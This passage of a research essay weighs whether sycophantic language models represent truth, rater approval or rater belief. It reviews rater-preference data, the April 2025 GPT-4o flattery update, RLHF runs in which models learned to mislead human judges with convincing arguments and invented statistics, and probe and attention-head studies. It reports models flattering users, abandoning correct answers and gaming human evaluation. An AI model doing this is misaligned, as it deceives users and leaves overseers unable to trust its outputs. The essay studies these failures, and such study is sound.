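A second pattern with the same ratio would raise the odds to four to one only if it were independent of the first. A thousand flattering answers from one model count as little more than one piece of evidence if they all come from the same habit.

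The result also depends on which hypotheses are included. If rater-belief content is added as a third hypothesis, all three start out equally likely, and the pattern has a probability of 0.6 under rater-belief content, then the probabilities become 44% for approval content, 33% for rater-belief content and 22% for truth content. Approval content is still the most likely of the three, but its probability is now below 50%.

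### Four questions that could separate the hypotheses

Better evidence would come from cases where the three hypotheses make more sharply different predictions. The predictions below are tendencies, because a defender of any hypothesis can explain away a conflicting result by supposing that another state in the model interfered.

| Question | Truth content | Approval content | Rater-belief content |
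|---|---|---|---|
| What did training reward when truth and approval came apart? | Mostly true answers, with approved falsehoods as exceptions | Whatever raters liked, including answers they knew were false | Answers that raters believed, including their honest mistakes |
| Does an internal truth signal survive when the model agrees with an error? | The signal normally drives the answer, so either the signal itself has gone wrong or something has overridden it | The signal may survive, but a separate forecast of approval drives the answer | The signal may survive, but a separate estimate of what the rater believes drives the answer |
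| Does agreement depend on the user's expertise? | Yes, because an expert's word is better evidence about the facts | Only if raters preferred deference to experts; otherwise the model agrees with novices just as readily | Yes, if expertise would persuade the rater; if the user is the rater, the user's stated opinion is enough |
| Do outputs change with the grader's known wishes? | No, as long as the facts and the question stay the same | Yes, even if the grader's beliefs stay the same | Only if the wishes reveal what the grader believes |

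## What raters rewarded when truth and approval came apart

A model's falsehoods are evidence that it represents approval rather than truth only if raters actually rewarded those falsehoods. Companies seldom publish the ratings they use to train their models, but researchers have analysed several public collections of ratings, and some have trained their own models to see what different rewards produce.

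### How often models agree with errors

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five feedback-trained assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. Later work usually starts from this study.

In the first task, the assistant commented on a solution to a maths problem, an argument or a poem. Its comments became more favourable when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and less favourable when the user claimed to dislike it. In the second, the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 then admitted to a mistake it had not made. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India.

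In the third task, the user tentatively suggested an answer, and a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%. The fourth task used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly when asked, so ignorance does not explain the mistakes they made when a user named the wrong poet. For example, Claude 2 analysed John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath after a user credited it to her.

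More recent models differ widely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. In one, a student has built a college application around an unsupported statistic and asks whether this is a good approach. A grading model judged whether each reply endorsed the claim or let it pass when it should have challenged it. Claude 4.6 Opus failed in this way about 0.2% of the time, GPT-5.2 about 5%, GPT-4o about 28% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48%. Developers use feedback training on nearly all models of this kind, so it does not by itself produce a high failure rate.

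The rate also depended on the user's manner, averaging 34% across the fourteen models when the user seemed hostile to disagreement and 14% when the user welcomed it. Hostility is good evidence that the user would dislike a correction but poor evidence that the claim is true, so this difference fits approval content rather well. However, a hostile user may also sound surer, which a model might take as a sign that the user knows something.

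*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches, with "uncertain" allowed as a third answer. Each model was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, making six settings. In each setting, the model answered every question once without the user's opinion and once after the user had stated a wrong one. The wrong opinion lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, by at most 5.2 percentage points.

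Individual answers changed more than overall accuracy did. Without reasoning, 12.1% of DeepSeek's correct answers became wrong and another 18.4% became "uncertain". Since accuracy fell so little, many other answers must have become correct, so part of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. With reasoning, Qwen gave the user's wrong answer on 56.1% of the questions where it had been uncertain. These errors are harder to interpret than Claude 2's mistake about Donne, because a model that starts out uncertain may have no correct answer to abandon.

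### What raters preferred

None of these tests shows what raters had rewarded. To find out, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from those features:

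P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they have the same amount, and α is the weight raters seem to have given the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

An answer with the advantage on one feature and equal on all the others had no more than about a 56% chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect in the main analysis, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one when the researchers left out part of the data. Truthfulness had the fifth-largest effect, so raters rewarded both agreement and truth.

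The formula is weak evidence of what raters do when they have to choose between an agreeable falsehood and an unwelcome truth. It scores the falsehood slightly higher when the two answers are otherwise equal, but that result comes from adding weights estimated from all the pairs, including many in which the user was right and truth and agreement did not conflict.

Sharma and colleagues tested that choice directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing replies convincing, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

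In the first test, the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the replies. The agreeable reply beat the bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction may have lost because it explained nothing, since it could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me". The explained correction usually beat the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still won 45% of the time.

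Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the explained corrections and the agreeable replies. They usually picked the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions, so agreement did not flatter them. When they chose the false reply, it had probably convinced them, although some may just have preferred how it was written. If they were convinced, the model state behind the reply would be correct whether it had approval content or rater-belief content.

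Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured agreement in three collections of ratings. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of a website compared two models' answers to their own questions. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

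Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena leaned towards the more agreeable answer by about 14 points. Results for invalid claims varied by dataset. For those about morals or relationships, for example, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly away from it.

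The most informative comparisons are those in which exactly one of the two answers endorsed a claim it should have challenged. The last column below can be derived from the two before it.

| Collection | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected answer did | Share of these comparisons won by the inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
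| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

The figures in the last column are close to the 50% that random choice would give, with a small lean towards agreement in two of the collections. They would be near zero if raters had recognised these mistakes and cared only about accuracy, and near 100% if raters had always wanted agreement. The answers also differed in length, detail and many other ways, which may have decided many of the choices.

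Raters penalized answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim more than answers that wrongly agreed with the user, which they largely tolerated. When only one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, it won 26% of the comparisons in Chatbot Arena, 39% in Community Alignment and 41% in HH-RLHF. We would expect this if raters like agreement for its own sake, but also if they sincerely share the user's belief, since they would then mistake a justified correction for an error. In Chatbot Arena, the rater and the user are the same person.

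Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that ratings like these could also teach a model to agree too often, even if raters never reward a falsehood. For example, if users are right in 80 of 100 conversations, raters might reward agreement in those 80 and correction in the other 20. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart earns 80 rewards by always agreeing and 20 by always correcting, so training will make it agree. When it later endorses a user's mistake, it gives an answer that raters neither approved of nor believed. That answer is therefore an error whether the model represents what is true, what raters approve of or what raters believe.

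### What training did with those preferences

Raters' preferences affect what a model's states represent only if training acted on those preferences. Sharma and colleagues examined this with best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising *N* has an effect somewhat like training the language model harder on the reward model's scores, but it leaves the language model unchanged.

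As *N* rose from 1 to 32 with Claude 2's reward model, feedback on arguments became more biased towards the user's view, but the selected answers repeated users' wrong suggestions and misattributions less often. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversations that the reward model scored, it consistently selected less sycophantic answers.

In a harsher test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 of its answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal grader that always preferred a truthful answer still selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because no truthful answer was available. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a false answer when a truthful one was available.

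During its actual reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give more biased feedback and repeat more misattributions. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pretraining or the imitation of written examples must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that training would have removed the habit if the reward model had strongly penalised it. Training therefore seems to have rewarded some of Claude 2's sycophancy and left the rest in place, and only the rewarded part supports the claim that the model represents approval.

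Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, with a language model as the grader. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. For each value they wrote two sets of grading instructions, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The set emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the grader's scores.

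After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and those trained on the opposites did so 36.9% of the time. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points, which is still small, and 20 values chosen at random had no consistent effect. But the copies differed only in their grading instructions, so the rewards must have caused the gap. No person approved any of these answers, so if the agreement shows that a state represents someone's approval, it is the grading model's approval.

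### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit this behaviour, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company scores answers on several measures, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy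 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Changing how much each reward signal counts can produce such a shift, even if nobody's preferences change. In an invented example, the main reward puts a correct answer two points ahead of an agreeable one, while users' ratings put the agreeable answer three points ahead. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, the correct answer leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If they count for half, the agreeable answer leads by half a point. Both models would have been rewarded for accuracy in training, but only the second would have been rewarded more for agreement when the two conflicted.

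OpenAI could see its own training data, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed or how often users had rewarded false answers.

The episode is better evidence for approval content than the misconceptions are, because users often give a thumbs-up when a response pleases them, not because they judge it accurate. They can reward a compliment without believing it, but when they reward the model for agreeing with their mistaken claims, they presumably believe those claims.

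Users' approval conflicted more clearly with the company's purposes. OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it, although some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. On a theory that the developer's purposes determine what a model represents, the flattery was a failure even while users were still rewarding it.

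### Errors that raters could not see

Raters who try to be accurate also reward errors they don't notice. In 2017, for example, people rewarded a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball because they thought it was grasping the ball.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers could check the results independently because people without a time limit had already determined the right answers to the questions, and each program had to pass about 34 tests.

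The rewards in training imitated human judgement. For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's verdicts in this task and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged outputs from the model before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more when they judged correctly. Training barely changed the share of correct outputs, but the raters approved more of the trained model's outputs and made more mistakes in judging them.

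| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

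The last column counts only questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The raters were still careful. For example, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradictory in ways a reader could catch. After training, they were more consistent, and some cited convincing but invented statistics. The model's programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on testing them. One incorrect program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could easily find its error.

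Raters in this experiment approved an output by judging it correct, so nearly the same answers would be errors under approval content and rater-belief content. The false answers that raters accepted would be errors only under truth content.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models by rewarding only correct outputs. Correctness rose, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, many raters said they were unsure, because training had not rewarded the models for arguing well. On the programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

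These runs separate convincing raters from being accurate, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary training. One grader made the models more convincing but barely more accurate, and the other did the reverse. In the run that rewarded only correct outputs, no rater's approval affected any update, so that training put no pressure on the models' states to represent approval. In the other runs, training changed what raters accepted without improving accuracy, and truth seems to explain little of what that training strengthened.

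The second of these conclusions depends on how ordinary the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the model's argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was correct.

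Chandna and colleagues reproduced part of the original result using the reward from general preferences. The score rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat, and the trained model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can fit a whole passage in its context, let the model reason before it answered, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the score rose.

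Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the omission was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen whole passages either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper does not mention this and that those judges had other help. They did not repeat the study with human raters or test the other reward model. For the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model. That part of the evidence from Wen's team is therefore weaker than it looked, though nobody has overturned it.

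The critique is as informative about content as the original. In most of the examples in the original runs, the model was not given the relevant passage, so it had no state that carried information about the right answer, and truth content was hardly possible. When the model and the grader were both given the passage, a reward based on ordinary people's preferences made the model much more accurate. Giving correct answers was then a good way to earn the reward, as the defenders of truth content suppose.

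### Agreement from training for warmth

Sycophancy can increase without any ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, with no rater or reward model scoring the new answers.

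The warm models made more errors than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points, and it was slightly larger if the user also expressed emotion.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not caused a general loss of ability. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style had error rates at most 3 percentage points higher than the originals, and in some conditions 13 points lower. Asking a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Training language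 models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

The extra agreement looks like a by-product of training, as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. Training strengthened whatever made the replies sound warm, which also increased agreement with false beliefs. Because no one had rewarded the false answers, they are not evidence that the internal states behind them represent anyone's approval. A habit of agreement can therefore be common and stable without supporting the claim that the model represents approval.

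Earlier ratings may still have contributed. GPT-4o, one of the five models, had already gone through feedback training, and learning a warm style might have brought out a habit that raters had rewarded. Ibrahim and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they did not start from models that had only been pretrained. But some models without feedback training also agree with users' errors, so ratings are unlikely to be the only cause.

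### How far rewarded errors count against truth content

Raters did reward errors, but the evidence is too mixed to make a decisive case that feedback-trained models represent approval rather than truth. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena record only raters' choices, so approval would fit every reward in them whatever the raters cared about. Once approval is known, truth would also add nothing to predicting the reward. Neither result would therefore prove anything about what the models represent. The useful evidence is how much truth affected the raters' choices.

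Truth made a clear difference when raters could recognise it. Truthful answers had an advantage in HH-RLHF, corrections with explanations usually beat persuasive falsehoods, and a reward learned from preferences raised accuracy once the grader could see the passage. If a state supplies the right answer when a user has expressed no opinion, training probably reinforced it largely because its answers were right. The rewarded errors give little reason to deny that such a state represents what is true.

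A state that determines whether the model gives the right answer or the user's has a different training history. In comparisons where only one answer agreed inappropriately with the user, raters chose that answer about half the time or slightly more. If the state represented truth, rewarded falsehoods should have been exceptions, but at least in these collections they were not. Users' ratings seem to have pushed the GPT-4o update further in the same direction. This evidence favours the view that the state represents approval or what raters believe over the view that it represents truth, perhaps by as much as the two-to-one ratio in the earlier invented example. This applies only to models whose raters behaved this way, and Claude 4.6 Opus's rate of 0.2% suggests that some developers' graders did not.

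The evidence hardly distinguishes what raters approved of from what they believed. In Wen and colleagues' study and the case of the robot hand, people approved of what they took to be correct. In Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT, the raters were often the people who had stated the mistaken belief. The case for approval content would be strongest if raters had knowingly rewarded false answers, but none of these studies identified raters who did.

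## Whether models track the truth while agreeing with an error

When a model agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5, it may or may not have reached the right answer first. On the *override account*, some state in the model tracks the correct answer, 6, and a later step replaces it with the user's 5. On the *redirection account*, the user's remark influences the calculation itself, so there may be no correct result to override. The model answers 5 in both cases, so researchers have to look inside it to tell them apart.

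### Reading and altering a model's internal states

At each token, every layer of a language model adds to a long list of numbers, called the model's activations. Much of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small model may have about 200 heads and a large one about 5,000. The next word depends on the activations at the last token of the prompt, so researchers mostly study the activations there.

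A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers collect the activations on many statements labeled true or false, train the probe to tell the two apart, and test it on new statements. A common score is the chance that the probe rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A good score shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it.

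Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what it uses. In ablation, they switch off a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and see what changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy a component's activations from one run into the other. If copying one attention head's output from a run without the user's opinion changes the model's answer from 5 back to 6, that head carried part of the opinion's effect. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations, which makes a behaviour more or less common.

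### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) defends the override account with experiments on twelve open-weight models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, a user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judged whether a bare statement was true. For each task, Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between the right and wrong versions.

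The two rankings shared many of their top heads, even though the tasks used different trivia questions. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for one task were also in the top 15 for the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on the true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these models register the user's error and agree anyway.

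The overlap is less surprising given that, in both tasks, one of the compared prompts contains a false claim and the other a true one. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, suggest that Pandey's heads therefore reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion. If so, the overlap would show that a model still separates false claims from true ones when a user makes them, but it would not explain how the model comes to agree with the user.

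A second worry is that Gemma-2-2B corrected the user in most of the trials, so the average signal might come from those trials and be missing when the model agreed. Results from another of Pandey's models, Qwen3-8B, largely address this. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion in a held-out set of questions, yet a probe trained to separate its wrong-opinion prompts from its right-opinion prompts also separated false statements from true ones, with a score of 0.85. The probe is unlikely to have picked up signs of a coming correction, because the model never corrected the user. This is the study's best evidence that a model can carry information about an error while agreeing with it.

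Qwen3-8B fits the rest of Pandey's account less well. Silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma-2-2B. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements stayed at 50%, which is what guessing would give, so this doesn't show that its knowledge survived. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' output with an average had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other components performing the same function.

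Pandey also looked for the point of override by comparing the trials in which a model agreed and those in which it did not. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the two kinds of trial differed most in the later-middle or late layers and less at the end. In Llama-3.1-70B, they differed most at the final layer, with no sign of an earlier peak. Even the earlier peak in the two smaller models is weak support for an override, because if a model had first reached the right answer in the trials where it agreed, the two kinds of trial should have looked alike until the override and separated afterwards.

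Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement. For each, they averaged a model's activations over examples of that behavior and subtracted the average over the remaining examples, which gives a direction in activation space. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost the same (cosine about 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.07). Adding the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by about 17 percentage points on average across layers, and changed genuine agreement and praise by about one point at most. So the model processes agreement with a false claim differently from agreement with a true one, though both responses repeat what the user said.

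But the unsteered model was almost never sycophantic on these easy questions, so the examples used to find the sycophantic direction are very unlikely to be mistakes it made on its own. The direction may show how the model processes an exchange that contains a false answer, rather than what leads it to give one. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested harder questions about common misconceptions, where about half of the unsteered model's answers agreed with the user's misinformation. Steering could still change the two kinds of agreement separately, though less cleanly. The researchers did not check that the model knew the answers to these questions, so some of the agreement may have come from ignorance.

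### When training changes how often a model agrees

If feedback training changes how a model uses its information about errors but not the information itself, the signal should survive large changes in sycophancy. Pandey examined four such changes. Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained base as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training (the stages after pretraining). Zephyr-7B is a version of Mistral-7B trained with direct preference optimization. For the other two, Pandey used direct preference optimization to train Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to correct wrong opinions and confirm right ones.

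| Change | Agreement with wrong opinions | Sign of the truth signal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B | 39% → 3.5% | Shared heads among the top 72: 57 → 51 |
| Mistral-7B, taught to correct users | 28% → 2% | Probe score: 0.844 → 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B, taught to correct users | 52% → 28% | Probe score: 0.674 → 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B | 3.6 times as high | Correlation between the heads' importance in the two tasks: 0.846 → 0.848 |

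The Llama comparison is striking but uncontrolled, because Meta may have changed many things between the releases. The two models that Pandey trained are better controlled, but their training rewarded telling right opinions from wrong ones, which would favor keeping the signal. Zephyr-7B is the most useful case here, because preference training made it agree with far more errors while the match between the two rankings of heads stayed the same.

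Some of the structure also forms before any feedback. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained, 7 of the top 15 heads were shared, compared with less than one expected by chance. This fits the view that pretraining gave some states their content and feedback changed how the model uses them.

### How an opinion can redirect the search for an answer

Chen and colleagues found evidence for the redirection account in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four-option science questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user named a wrong option, so every remaining error was sycophantic.

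Their experiment had a useful control. In one version of each prompt, a user says "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's answer changes from D to B. In another version, the user gives no opinion, but the researchers swap the letters on the two options. The answer again changes from D to B, this time because B now labels the correct text. Chen and colleagues copied activations from the original run into each of these runs, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

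recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed)

Here Δ is the model's next-token score for the original letter minus its score for the new one. Suppose the original letter is D, and Δ is 4 in the original run and −2 once the user has said B. If copying one layer's activations raises Δ to 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying had almost no effect in the letter-swapped run before layer 17, so the model's answer seems to form only from that layer on. In the run with the user's opinion, copying began to restore the original answer at about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before any answer formed.

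Two groups of heads accounted for much of this. Probes on the output of the early group, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, could decode which answer the user had suggested but little about which was correct. Probes on the later group could decode the correct answer when the user gave no opinion and the user's answer when they did, so the later heads encoded whichever answer the model was going to give. Agreement fell from 100% to 13.5% when the outputs of just four opinion heads were replaced with their outputs from the run without an opinion. The opinion signal was spread over more heads in the other two models.

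The opinion heads did not simply copy an answer letter. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when a user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and eight of the ten also recurred when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, without any options.

On this evidence, the user's remark had already changed which answer the later heads would retrieve, so the model did not first retrieve D and then swap it for B. But Chen and colleagues probed only selected heads at the last token. The model may still have represented the correct option as correct at the earlier tokens where that option appears, and then retrieved the other one.

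Post-training seems to have acted mainly on the early step. Seven of the ten opinion heads were already among the ten strongest early heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any instruction tuning or feedback. The strongest opinion heads had more than twice as much effect in the tuned model as in the base model, while the later heads had almost exactly the same effect in both. Post-training includes more than ratings, so ratings may not have caused the whole increase.

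### When the override and redirection accounts could both hold

The two accounts may describe different situations. Pandey's user asks whether a claim is correct, so the model has to assess it. Chen and colleagues ask for an answer, using prompts that end partway through the model's own reply, just before the letter. A user's suggestion could change which letter the model chooses even if the model also carries a signal that the suggestion is false.

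When the user proposed no answer and just said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of Llama-3.1-8B's ten most important heads were the same as before. Several of the new heads encoded the correct answer after the user's challenge, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. This looks more like an override of the correct answer. However, the model had just given the correct answer in these conversations, so the heads could be encoding *the earlier answer* rather than *the right answer*. Conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong would distinguish the two possibilities.

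*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of challenge in two smaller models. The heads that best predicted a reversal attended heavily to the user's words of doubt. The direction that predicted a reversal overlapped only slightly with directions that earlier researchers had linked to truth, which suggests that resisting a user and representing the facts are partly separate. Pandey attributes the small overlap to differences in prompt format.

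### How far the findings generalise

Results for one model or one kind of claim may not carry over to others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. Probes trained to detect giving way on facts scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering directions for the two behaviours were closely aligned in Gemma (a cosine of 0.84) and roughly perpendicular in Llama (−0.11).

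The Gemma result shows how easily one could mistake a sycophancy signal for a truth signal. Stating an opinion is not a factual error, so whatever agreement with opinions and agreement with false claims have in common cannot be a signal of factual error. It might represent something like *giving way to the user*. In five of Pandey's models, the two kinds of agreement involved some of the same heads, but the heads wrote nearly perpendicular patterns in the two cases. A head involved in both may therefore represent different things in each.

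Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B with opposite claims on the same topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". The model often agreed with both. Steering it away from agreement reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The two kinds of agreement occupied different regions of activation space, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to read a distinction from activations without being able to write it into them. The regions may also differ because of topic, since most of the sycophantic cases were about tastes and the comparison cases were about facts.

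Genadi and colleagues found an even wider gap between how well probes predicted behaviour and how well their directions controlled it. In Gemma-3-4B, probes on the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, predicted a reversal with up to 97% accuracy. But steering those blocks with a probe's direction lowered accuracy after the user's challenge from 42.6% to 39.6%, whereas a random direction raised it to 45.1%. Steering the attention heads raised it to 53.6%. The feed-forward blocks contained the information, but the probe's direction there was a poor guide to what produced the behaviour.

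### What a readable signal shows about content

Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activations that a user's claim is false, even as the model agrees with it. Whether the model represents the claim *as false* is a further question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating a state as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

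- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the state is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts and a rewording makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to plants.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

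High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that could classify statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up a feature that matched truth in the original data but not in the negated statements. Negation is fairly easy to test, but other features that correlate with truth are harder to rule out, because on almost any list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe, that scientists accept and that anyone can check online.

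Pandey's signal does reasonably well on accuracy, with probe scores of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in a fourth. It also has some uniformity, since nearly the same heads ranked highest with a second set of trivia questions. It is weakest on use, because a model that relied on these heads to tell whether claims are false should get worse at judging true-or-false statements without them, and Gemma-2-2B did not. Other heads may have compensated, or the shared heads may help the model contradict a user without being what it uses to judge the facts.

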